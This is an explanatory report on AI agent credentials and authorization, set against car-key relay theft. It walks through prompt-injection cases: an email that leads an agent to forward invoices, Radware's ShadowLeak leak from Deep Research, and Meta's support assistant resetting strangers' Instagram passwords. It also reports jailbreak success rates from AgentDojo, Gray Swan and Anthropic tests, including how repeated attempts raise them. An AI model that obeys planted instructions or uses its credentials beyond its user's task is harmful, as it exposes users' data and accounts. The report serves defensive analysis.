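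These percentages don't measure the share of cars on the road that a thief could open, because ADAC counts a rare model the same as a bestseller and tests cars when they are new, while many drivers keep theirs for more than a decade. Avto magazin gives a similar warning about the 17 brands for which ADAC has found no protected car. Tesla is among them only because of an older Model S and Model X.

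Owners of older cars can rarely add UWB. According to Autorevue, manufacturers do not support retrofitting, and independent firms offer it for only a few models. The parts alone cost more than €1,000 because they include new door handles, antennas and wiring. More drivers are using a phone as the key, but ADAC considers it too early to judge how safe phones are in general because there are no independent tests.

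### Remedies that involve the driver

Many carmakers chose a cheaper remedy than measuring distance, a motion sensor that switches the key off after it has lain still for a while. A relay then cannot reach a key left on a hall table overnight. Which? (2020) reported that most manufacturers had introduced such keys by 2020. BMW told ADAC that since March 2018 its keys had switched off after two minutes without movement. It also offered new keys to owners of many older models, paying 70% of the cost. The owner paid the rest, plus about €150 for changes to the car's software.

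ADAC rates this protection as only moderate, because the key still responds while its owner is walking around with it and for the first few minutes after the owner puts it down. The club waits five minutes before checking whether a key has switched off. It therefore lists many of the cars with motion sensors as cars it could open and start, with a note about the sensor. That seems fair, though it may understate how much the sensor protects someone who parks at home and leaves the key in a drawer all night.

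Which? found that owners of Subarus and Mercedes could turn off their keys themselves after locking the car. This removes the delay, but the driver has to remember to do it every time, which isn't necessary with a motion sensor.

Some drivers can also turn off the keyless function and go back to pressing a button. Autorevue reports that ADAC advises owners of unprotected cars to check whether theirs allows this. With the function off, a thief with a relay has no signal to pass on while the key sits in a pocket. Pressing the button is also evidence of intent, which a UWB key does not provide. A UWB car may still unlock for a stranger who pulls the handle while the owner stands beside it.

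A PIN checks the person at the wheel instead of the key. Which? reported that Tesla offers one that the driver must enter before the car will start. It works however the thief got in, including with a stolen or copied key, and does not depend on an accurate clock. It does not protect the car's contents, because the thief has already opened the doors. A thief who has watched the driver enter the PIN can also use it, and drivers have to type it before every journey.

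## What does a credential prove when an AI agent uses it?

People use online services from anywhere, so a mail or payment service cannot use distance as a backup check the way a car can. It accepts or rejects each request mainly on the basis of the credential sent with it, and what that credential proves depends on how the agent got it.

The simplest kind of credential is an *API key*, a long secret string that a service issues to a developer. The developer stores the key in the agent's settings, and the agent sends it with every request. The service can use the key to identify which account to charge or whose data to open, but not to determine who asked the agent to do what.

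An agent can also work through its user's browser session. When a person logs in, the website gives the browser a cookie, and the browser returns it with each later request so the person does not have to log in again. When an agent clicks and types in that browser, the browser sends the same cookie. The agent can therefore do almost anything its user could do on the site, except where the site asks for the password again.

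OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a user grant narrower access without handing over a password. The service shows the user a page listing the permissions the agent requests, such as reading mail or sending it. If the user agrees, the service issues a token that works only for those permissions, called scopes, and usually only for a limited time. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes this consent step as the main way for consumers to give agents authority over their accounts.

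### Whoever has the token

Most OAuth tokens are *bearer tokens*. RFC 6750, the internet standard for them (Jones and Hardt, 2012), defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in the same ways, without having to prove possession of a cryptographic key. API keys and session cookies generally work the same way, although the standard does not cover them.

A bearer token is easier to copy than a passive car key, which never transmits its secret. The agent sends the token itself with every request, much as early car remotes broadcast their serial numbers. Online services encrypt the connection, so an eavesdropper cannot simply record the token, but a copy taken from a log file or a developer's laptop works as well as the original.

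A valid token also reveals little about the task. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that an ordinary scope, such as permission to send email, does not specify the recipient, the content or the job the user had in mind. When a user asks an agent to "triage these tickets", the agent works out the steps after the user has granted access, so the user cannot have approved those steps on the consent page.

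South makes a related comparison with older software, where a button click or submitted form clearly records what the user wanted. An agent has to interpret loose instructions, sometimes from a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice. The click on the consent page is still a deliberate act, like pressing the button on a car fob, but the driver presses the fob each time, while the agent's user may click once for months of actions.

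### One name or two

An agent *impersonates* its user when the service cannot tell the two apart. This happens when the agent acts in a browser session without announcing itself, or presents a token that names only the user. South wants agents to use delegated authority instead, with credentials that show whom the agent is acting for and that it is a separate party. An OAuth extension for exchanging tokens already allows this, because it lets the new token have one field for the user and another for the agent.

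| Credential | What the service can establish | Name in the service's log |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The sender has this account's key | The account, often that of the company running the agent |
| Browser session | The sender has this user's login cookie | The user |
| OAuth token naming only the user | The user's account allows these actions | The user |
| OAuth token naming both | The user's account allows this agent these actions | The user and the agent |

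The agent's name in a token matters most when something has gone wrong. If a service's log records only the user, it can mislead an investigator, as a car's log can after a relay theft. If it also records the agent, the investigator can at least see that software made the request. A service could also set stricter rules for agents, such as asking the user to confirm a payment to a new payee. But a token with both names still does not show that the user wanted a particular payment.

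### What agent tools ask for

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for finding and calling tools. South reports that MCP's first design had no authentication. Its developers have since settled on OAuth, but that covers only the agent's connection to the MCP server. The server must then log in to the service that does the work, such as Salesforce or GitHub, and South found that as of October 2025 this login often relied on custom arrangements. The service may therefore receive a credential that identifies the MCP server but not the person who started the task.

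MCP also adopted a way for any agent to register itself with a server and receive credentials automatically. This is convenient when thousands of agents need to reach thousands of tools, but South warns that it creates large numbers of anonymous clients. A server can then recognise a returning agent without knowing who runs it.

A study cited by Surapani and colleagues found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A rising share of them take actions instead of just looking things up. The count does not show how many of the tools require a credential or what kind they accept.

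Surapani and colleagues also report that the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can all authenticate an agent or limit which tools it may call. The service receiving a call can then identify the agent, but not the user's task that justifies the call. The researchers conclude that few documented deployments can reliably trace each action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let them contest it afterwards. They based this judgement on 89 written sources rather than a survey of running systems, so it doesn't show what share of agents fall short.

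### The compiler and the billing file

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the classic account of a program misusing valid authority. It describes a compiler at a company that sold computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. That directory also contained the company's billing records.

Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed this name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler could write there. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

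The user had no permission to write to the billing file, and the compiler had no need to. The compiler had authority from the company to keep statistics and from the user to save the user's output. When it asked to open a file, it could not specify which authority it was using. A program in this position is a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its own legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks it.

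Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference to a file that includes permission to use it. Users would hand the compiler a capability for their output file instead of its name. Since no user had a capability for the billing file, nobody could make the compiler write debugging output there.

Surapani and colleagues see the same problem in agents, with some differences. The compiler always handled a file name the same way, while an agent's decision depends on the text it reads and can vary between runs. An agent's authority may also come from several people and companies. The misleading request often arrives in something the agent reads, such as an email, so the person who misleads the agent need not be its user.

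### An inbox with one bad message

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email. The agent's OAuth token lets it read and send mail, because the user sometimes asks it to write replies.

1. The agent asks the mail service for today's messages and presents its token.
2. The service checks the token and returns the messages.
3. One of them, from a stranger, contains text asking for recent invoices to go to an outside address. The agent treats this text as an instruction, which makes it a case of prompt injection.
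4. The agent asks the service to forward the invoices and presents the same token.
5. The service checks the token again and forwards them.

In step 4 the service receives a token and a command to forward some invoices to an address. It can verify that the token is genuine, has not expired and allows sending. The request does not include the user's instruction, which was only to summarise. The service stores the stranger's message and delivered it to the agent moments earlier, but nothing in the request links it to that message.

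The service's reasoning runs parallel to the car's.

| | Car | Mail service |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A reply to the car's challenge | A token sent with a request to forward invoices |
| Check | The reply is correct | The token is genuine, current and valid for sending |
| First assumption | The reply came from the car's own key | The request came from the agent that the user approved |
| Second assumption | The key is near the car | The request is part of the agent's task |
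| Third assumption | The owner is near the key | The agent's task came from the user |
| Fourth assumption | The owner wants the car open | The user wants these invoices forwarded |

A relay makes the car's second assumption false. In the inbox, the request comes from the right agent and the user did give it a task, but that task doesn't include forwarding invoices. In both cases, one false assumption partway through the reasoning leads the system to the wrong conclusion about what the person wants.

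A read-only token would have stopped this, because the service would have refused to forward anything. That works well for an agent that only writes summaries, but it doesn't help a user who also wants replies sent, because permission to send covers both a reply to a colleague and a forwarded invoice. A limit can also be lost when one agent passes a request to another. In a similar example from Surapani and colleagues, the main agent passes the stranger's request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user had asked only for reading. The second agent then acts with its own valid credential.

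Capabilities would face a similar difficulty. An agent given a capability only for today's messages could not forward last month's invoices, even if a stranger persuaded it to try. But someone has to decide which capabilities a task needs before the agent starts. This is easy for "summarise my inbox", while for "deal with my inbox" it may be impossible without giving the agent access to nearly everything.

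### Stolen tokens and steered agents

In *token theft*, unlike in the inbox example, someone copies the agent's credential, perhaps from a settings file, and uses it from another machine. The agent doesn't have to be running, just as a copied car key works without the original. If the token expires after an hour, the thief can use it only until then, unless the thief can also renew it. An API key with no expiry date works until someone cancels it.

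A *steered agent* keeps its credential but uses it for a purpose set by someone other than its principal. This is closer to a relay, because the attacker never learns the secret and depends on the genuine agent, as a relay thief depends on the genuine key, so a longer token or a stronger cipher makes no difference.

One failure can lead to the other, since an attacker may steer an agent into revealing its token and then use the token elsewhere. They still need different remedies. Cancelling a stolen token stops the thief from using it, but replacing a steered agent's token doesn't help if the agent will read the same message again.

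The comparison with a relay is weaker for what the device does. A car key interprets nothing, while an agent reads the stranger's text, decides what to do about it and composes a new request. The agent may also ignore the text or warn its user. Surapani and colleagues accept that training makes models less likely to propose unauthorised actions, but they regard it as a first filter because it doesn't rule those actions out.

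A steered agent can also do more harm than a relayed key, which only opens and starts one car, because the agent chooses its actions and might do anything its credentials allow. The attack is also easier to arrange. A relay needs equipment near the car and the key at the same moment, whereas an attacker's email can sit in an inbox until the agent reads it.

The biggest difference is in what the service could measure. During a relay, the key is in the wrong place, which a car with an accurate clock can detect. The steered agent may be running on the right machine with the right token, but for the wrong purpose. The relay is therefore a good model of what the mail service receives, but Hardy's compiler is a better model of what happens inside the agent.

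### A decision at every tool call

Surapani and colleagues propose that systems decide on authorisation each time an agent calls a tool, and not just when it first receives a credential. They define this "tool invocation moment" broadly, so that it covers reading a file as well as making a payment. When a user delegates to an agent and the agent calls a tool, possession of a credential does not prove that the right principal has authorised this action, within the intended limits and in the current circumstances.

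To answer the question, a system needs more information than a token usually carries. Surapani and colleagues list the chain of people and programs behind the call, the operation, its target and arguments, the scope of the delegation, the time or session, and evidence of where the request came from. In the inbox example, the mail service receives the operation, the target and the arguments, including the outside address. The only scope it has is a general permission to send. It has no information showing that the task was a summary or that the idea of forwarding came from a stranger.

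The researchers distinguish two kinds of record that such a decision would combine. The first traces authority from the user, through the company that runs the agent, to the agent itself. The second traces information from the source of a text to the action it prompted. An email account appears in both because an agent needs permission to use it and reads other people's messages there. The forwarding request should fail under both, because the user authorized only a summary and the text that prompted the request came from someone with no authority over the invoices.

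The principle of checking every access is decades old, and Surapani and colleagues claim only to apply it to agents. They also treat the model's choice of tool as an input to the access decision, which a separate control makes. This seems right, because the stranger's message has already influenced the model by the time it chooses a tool.

Tracing the information is hard because a model takes in the user's request and the emails together, and it may not be clear afterwards which sentence led to which action. A rule that no email may prompt an action would also block useful work, since a user who asks an agent to pay this month's bills wants it to act on the information in those bills. The system would have to distinguish the bills the user meant from a stranger's, and the review acknowledges that there is no agreed way to specify such a task so that a service can enforce it.

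### When the user agrees and the service does not

In the inbox example, the service permits an action that the user does not want. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court over the reverse case, in which customers want to use an agent that the service does not want. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an Assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's password-protected account. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and told it to stop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued four days later, alleging computer fraud because Perplexity did not disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*).

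On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ruled for Amazon, finding "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had obtained. She reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold about a week later.

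At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could say "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy, according to a report on Stockopedia. A hire car may be a useful analogy. If the driver lends the key to a friend, the car will start even if the rental contract forbids lending it. The car cannot detect the breach, so the rental company has to rely on the contract.

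On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the ruling depended on how the Assistant works. The Assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions for navigating the site. Only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore held that "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" was the customer, with the Assistant's help, and that Amazon was unlikely to win under either hacking law.

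The ruling is narrow: it was a preliminary view of the evidence and left open claims based on Amazon's terms of service. The judges also said the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose company contacts Amazon's servers directly. They were considering tasks that customers had set themselves, so the ruling does not settle who "accesses" a site when the agent follows instructions in a stranger's text.

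The ruling may also discourage agents from identifying themselves, as South wants them to, instead of passing as their users. Under the ruling, it is safer for a developer to have the agent work through the customer's own computer and login. An agent that connects from its company's servers, under its own name, would be easier for Amazon to recognise but might carry more legal risk. Developers could still disclose that an agent is at work in the browser, and claims under Amazon's terms may yet lead them to do so.

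On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, as FindLaw reports, but the court left it in place on 10 September. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026) writes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. Because the August ruling depended on which computers communicated with Amazon, new facts about Perplexity's servers could reopen the question of access.

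The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that Muse keeps what users share in secure storage and can use that information without seeing it. If so, passwords should be harder to steal through Muse, but that would not stop someone from steering Muse into using them.

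## How have agents' genuine credentials been misused, and how often do such attempts succeed?

In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts without first stealing a password or a token. Instagram's owner, Meta, had connected an AI assistant to its account recovery system to help people who were locked out. The attackers asked for help with other people's accounts, and the system let them reset the passwords.

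### Twenty thousand Instagram accounts

The firmest account is Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general. Users who are locked out can ask the support tool to email them a password reset link. Because of a bug, the system did not check that the email address belonged to the account, and it sent links to unrelated addresses. Anyone who received such a link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from the owner's phone.

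Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. That averages about 460 accounts a day, though the pace was probably uneven because instructions began circulating widely only at the end of May. Some people may have known about the weakness earlier, since Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that Telegram users had discussed it since March.

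The total of 20,225 may be too high. In Nebraska, Meta counted 37 users who had no two-factor authentication, whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Meta calls this count an upper bound because some of these users may have been recovering their own accounts. If Meta compiled the total in the same way, it is an upper bound too, although this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* gives it as a minimum.

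The support assistant's role in the best-known hacks is less certain. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that pro-Iranian images appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior Space Force official. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* also lists the retailer Sephora as a victim. Meta confirmed the White House hack but did not explain how it happened, so the link to the support assistant rests on the timing and the hackers' claims.

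### The assistant or the check behind it

Meta maintains that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a separate piece of code, while most press reports describe hackers tricking a chatbot. Meta says the system sent a reset link to the wrong address. Krebs on Security, drawing on the hackers' own video, reports that the assistant first added a new address to the account and then sent a one-time code to that address. In both versions, the system never verified that the person asking owned the account.

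Meta's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Before relaunching the tool, Meta plans to repair the check that compares the email address with the one on file, and a working check would block a stranger's reset even if the assistant had agreed to it. But Meta had also chosen to let the assistant start a reset at a stranger's request, which made the assistant depend heavily on the checks behind it. When Meta announced the wider release in March 2026, in an update to *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram*, it promised to resolve problems "from start to finish" and listed password resets among the assistant's tasks.

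The assistant was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it used Meta's authority for people who had no authority over the accounts. The attackers talked to it directly, so they didn't need to hide an instruction in an email. The failed assumption was that someone asking to recover an account is its owner.

Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* argues that a human support worker would have sensed something wrong when a stranger tried to redirect a celebrity's recovery email. Some would have, but Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, points out that attackers also talk human support staff into giving them access. A person might have noticed the request for the White House account and still approved thousands of requests for ordinary accounts.

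Stack Overflow also proposes a rule, enforced outside the model, that the system change the recovery email only when the request comes from the owner's logged-in session. This would have stopped the attack, but it would also shut out many of the people the tool was meant to help, because they could not log in. A recovery system has to rely on something the owner registered earlier, such as an email address or a phone, and it is much harder to run safely when the owner has lost that too.

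### Did location serve as a proximity check?

According to Krebs on Security, the hackers' video showed an attacker who appeared to be connecting from in or near the account owner's home town. Engadget infers that the assistant relied on the owner's location, while Quartz (2026) states more firmly that Meta's support system used physical location as a check.

Meta has not confirmed this, and its letter to Nebraska does not mention location. Meta's closest statement, from December 2025 and quoted by Engadget, is about recognising a person's usual device and "familiar locations". That statement describes account recovery in general and comes from a different part of Meta's announcement than the passage on the assistant. Location therefore probably affected how much the system trusted a request, but no published test shows whether the same request from another continent would have failed.

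If location did count, it was a weak check of proximity. Websites usually estimate location from the connection's network address, which shows where the traffic joins the public internet, not where the person is. Someone who controls the path of the messages can make that estimate wrong, as a relay makes a distant car key appear to be nearby.

More accurate location measurement would protect Instagram accounts much less than it protects cars. A car door opens only when the key is within about a metre, and few strangers stand that close to the owner. An account owner's home town may have 100,000 people, including the owner's former partner and colleagues, and all of them could pass even a perfectly accurate location check.

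Two-factor authentication prevented account takeovers because it required something the attackers lacked. The hackers reported that their method failed against every account with two-factor authentication enabled. Engadget corrected its story to explain that attackers could request resets for these accounts but could not take them over.

Meta has not published its logs, but the upper bound shows a limit in its records. Meta could identify resets made through the tool but could not always tell whether a thief or the owner then logged in. An owner who has changed email address may leave a similar trace to a thief. Like the car's log after a relay attack, Meta's records can be accurate about the event and still leave doubt about who was behind it.

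Stack Overflow suggests watching for one sensitive action that repeats across unrelated accounts. The number of resets might not have stood out, since a service of Instagram's size must handle a great many genuine ones every day. Resets sent to addresses not on file would have been a much better signal, but a system that recorded the mismatch could have refused the request.

Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled the unused links. It also made affected users authenticate again. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that takeovers apparently continued after Meta announced a fix. The fix may have been incomplete, or attackers may still have been using accounts they had entered before it.

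### Stolen tokens from a sales chatbot

The Salesloft Drift attacks of August 2025 were a plain case of token theft. Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers used these tokens to export data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August, and that the campaign may have affected more than 700 organisations. The attackers then searched the data for other credentials, such as passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud. The internet company Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

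The security firm Mandiant, which investigated for Salesloft, found that intruders had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens from there, so they didn't have to deceive the chatbot. Each customer had approved Drift, and Salesforce accepted each token as evidence that the request came from Drift. The first assumption in the mail service's reasoning, that the request comes from the approved agent, was therefore false.

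The Drift thieves took hundreds of companies' tokens from one place, whereas a relay thief gets one car at a time. A supplier that connects to hundreds of customers has to keep hundreds of working credentials, and this concentration contributed as much to the damage as the weakness of any single token.

The logs were more useful than a car's because they showed which network addresses and software the requests came from. The thieves' activity appeared under Drift's connection, as the real product's would, but investigators could identify it by its unfamiliar addresses and software. The attackers deleted the records of their search jobs, but Google found that this had not affected the underlying logs and urged customers to review them. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens, which ended access through them. Each affected customer still had to find and replace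 any other credentials the thieves had read in its data.

### A research agent that read the wrong email

The same summer, the security firm Radware demonstrated that an attacker could steer an agent without stealing a token. It used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches many sources and writes a report. Users could connect the agent to a Gmail account to let it use their messages. Radware sent an email containing hidden instructions, and when the user asked the agent to research their inbox, it sent personal information from other messages to a website Radware controlled. Radware reported the flaw, which it named ShadowLeak, to OpenAI in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it before Radware published its findings in September.

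Researchers demonstrated this attack without stealing from real customers. Their demonstration shows that the attack was possible in a widely used product, but not how often anyone tried it.

Gmail's first assumption was correct, since the request for messages came from the agent that the user had approved. Reading the messages even looked like part of the agent's task. After Gmail handed them over, the agent began pursuing a goal set by the sender of one email.

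A read-only token would have stopped the forwarded invoices in the earlier inbox example, but not this leak, because the agent sent the information out through the web instead of by email. Reading mail and accessing the web were each reasonable permissions for a research assistant, and the harm came from combining them. Gmail could not have blocked the web transfer because it was not involved in that step.

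The user's employer would have learned little from the records. Gmail could log only that an approved application had read some messages. The data then left from OpenAI's servers instead of the user's computer, so a company monitoring its own network would not have seen it leave. Only OpenAI was in a position to connect what the agent read with what it sent.

### What the AI tool did in the Binance theft

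On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. Binance's account of the theft mentions an AI tool, but the tool's role is smaller and less clear than some headlines suggest.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's report of 3 November. In June an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked with whom. In September they compromised a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used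 stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions.

These details do not show whether the attackers steered the AI tool with planted text or used it from the engineer's computer as the engineer would have, with whatever access it gave. In the second case, the tool would have followed the attackers' instructions as if they came from an employee. The error would have been about who was asking, as in the Instagram case, and any other internal program with the same access might have worked just as well.

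Ori Segal, the head of a security company, takes a similar view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He attributes all of the attack except the step on 20 October to familiar weaknesses, such as reused credentials and overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model", he told the paper. He still considers the attack the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what attackers can do with a victim's own AI tools.

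The final step of the theft resembles a relay attack more closely than the AI step does. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The attackers had submitted unauthorised withdrawals through a service with legitimate access. As in a relay attack on a car, the keys could stay secret while the system approved transactions that nobody at Binance wanted. Within four minutes, 233 million units of the currency XRP had left five of the company's wallets.

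Binance has not released the logs. Its first statement traced the withdrawals to one engineer's laptop and did not mention an AI tool. The report four days later covered events going back to June. The investigators could identify the computer and credentials used from a record of the final requests, but they needed evidence from other machines to work out who had controlled them.

### Rates from controlled tests

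None of these cases gives a success rate. Meta counted the accounts that attackers probably entered, but not the failed attempts, and nobody knows how many hidden instructions agents have read and ignored. Researchers can count successes and failures in a controlled test, where they give an agent valid access to simulated services and place hostile text in what it reads.

AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, became a standard test of this kind. It has 97 ordinary tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel booking, and 629 security cases that each pair one of these tasks with an attacker's goal. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out that goal. In the first results, attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a separate attack detector lowered the success rate to 8%.

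Those results depended on which attacks the researchers tried. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, described a new round of AgentDojo tests on an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. After specialists developed attacks for this model, the strongest worked 81% of the time. The agent was the same in both cases, so the lower figure mostly measured how well the old attacks suited it.

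In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to find weaknesses in 22 AI agents across 44 realistic scenarios. Andy Zou and colleagues report that participants made 1.8 million attempts and that more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. Participants instructed agents directly as well as hiding text in their sources, so the figure doesn't measure prompt injection alone. For most of the forbidden actions, participants got nearly every agent to comply within 10 to 100 attempts.

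When Anthropic began a trial of an agent for the Chrome browser in August 2025, it tested 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the product's new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with further safeguards. The second test used a different attacker, which adapted its attempts, so comparing the two results gives only a rough measure of the improvement, but the drop is large enough to suggest real progress.

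Attacks can succeed at very different rates against a model alone and against a product that uses it. On a Gray Swan test in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety-test report Anthropic published with the model, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts. The browser figure of 1% alone would make the same model look much safer.

These figures are for models from 2024 and 2025, which their developers have since replaced, so they don't measure the rates for agents in use at the end of 2026.

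### Why one attempt is the wrong unit

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. Reducing the success rate from 10% to 1% makes a single attempt ten times less likely to work, but an attacker can make up for this with roughly ten times as many attempts.

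Real attempts are not independent, and the formula predicts more successes than the tests found.

| Model tested | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | more than 99.99% | 80% |

The last row comes from the US AI Safety Institute, which repeated its attacks 25 times because a model can respond differently to the same text. Repeating them raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, fewer than one in a billion attacks would have failed all 25 times, but a fifth did.

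The likely reason is that some goals are much harder to achieve than others. Suppose that an agent gives way on 10% of attempts in half of all situations and never in the other half. Its average rate is 5%. After 100 attempts in each situation, an attacker will almost certainly have succeeded at least once in every situation in the first half and never in the second, so about 50% of situations will have been compromised. The average rate doesn't distinguish situations in which the agent is safe from those in which repeated attempts will eventually succeed. A company deciding what an agent may do would need the results for each kind of action, because resistance to sending a rude message is weak evidence of resistance to making a payment.

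An attacker can resend an email, or send it to many people, at almost no cost. If 10,000 agents each read one hostile email and 1% of such attempts succeed, about 100 agents will follow the email's instructions on average. The actual number could be far from 100, because agents that run the same model tend to fail on the same text. The attacker may also have tested many versions in private before sending the victim the first message.

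A car can be protected against the UWB attack in *Ghost Peak* by requiring several consecutive distance measurements that place the key nearby. Having an agent read a suspicious email several times gives much less protection, because the text that misled it the first time is still there.

Success rates in tests can also overstate the danger. Competition attackers are skilled, know roughly what the agent is doing and can be sure that it will read their text. A real attacker may have none of these advantages, and a company may notice and block the sender after a few failures. A thief trying a relay on a parked car risks being seen each time, while the sender of a hostile email risks little by failing unless the service detects the attempt and can act against the sender.

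## Would challenge-response keys stop the misuse of agents' credentials?

The cars that thieves open with a relay already use challenge-response. Most agents use bearer tokens, which lack even this protection. If agents signed each request with a secret key, their credentials would be about as secure as a passive car key. A thief who copied a token from a log could no longer use it, but a stranger could still get the agent itself to sign a request.

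### Tying a token to a key

The main standard for this is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension that Fett, Campbell and colleagues define in *RFC 9449*. It uses a pair of keys. The client, here the software that runs the agent, keeps the private key and uses it to make signatures. The public key can only check signatures, so the client can safely give it to anyone.

1. The client creates the key pair. When it requests a token, it sends the public key along with a proof that it has signed with the private key.
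2. The server that issues tokens checks the signature and ties the new token to that public key, for example by writing a fingerprint of the key into the token.
3. For each later request, the client signs a new proof. This states the request's method (such as GET to fetch data or POST to submit it), the web address, the time and a unique number. It also includes a hash of the token, a short value that in practice no other token will match.
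4. The client sends the request with both the token and the proof.
5. The service checks the signature, compares the method, address and hash with what it received, and makes sure the proof is recent. It also confirms that the key behind the signature is the one tied to the token. If any check fails, it refuses the request.

The unique number lets a service reject a proof it has already seen. Fett and colleagues suggest using at least 96 random bits. With 96 bits, the chance that any two of a billion proofs share a number by accident is roughly 1 in 160 billion (about N²/2⁹⁷ for N proofs). Services can't always store every number when several servers handle the same address, so they also accept each proof only briefly, preferably for seconds or minutes.

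The address in the proof protects against a dishonest service. An agent has to show its token to every service it uses, and one of them could try the token elsewhere. This fails with DPoP because the proof contains the address the client made it for. The hash prevents a similar attack when an agent uses one key for two people's accounts, because a proof made for one person's token won't work with the other's.

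In DPoP's basic form, the client supplies the time instead of answering a challenge, like Paulson's alternative key fob, which encrypts the date. Someone who controls the client could therefore sign proofs with future dates and use them later on another machine. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who does this to get round the bank's audit controls. The service would then have evidence that the sender has a proof, but not that the sender has the key.

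Services can prevent this by supplying an unpredictable value that the client must include in its next proofs. This is a real challenge-response exchange, and it sometimes requires an extra round trip. A service can avoid most of the delay by sending the next value with an ordinary reply.

### What the signature leaves out

A DPoP proof covers the request's method and the main part of its address, but not the query string, the body or most of the headers. Fett and colleagues chose this to keep the system simple. They rely on the encrypted connection to protect the rest of the message on its way to the service.

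In the earlier inbox example, a stranger's email led an agent to forward invoices to an outside address. A mail service might well use one web address for all sending and read the recipient, text and attachments from the request body. The proof for forwarding the invoices would then contain the same method and web address as the proof for replying to a colleague. The two proofs would differ only in the time and the unique number, and in the token's hash if the agent had renewed its token in between.

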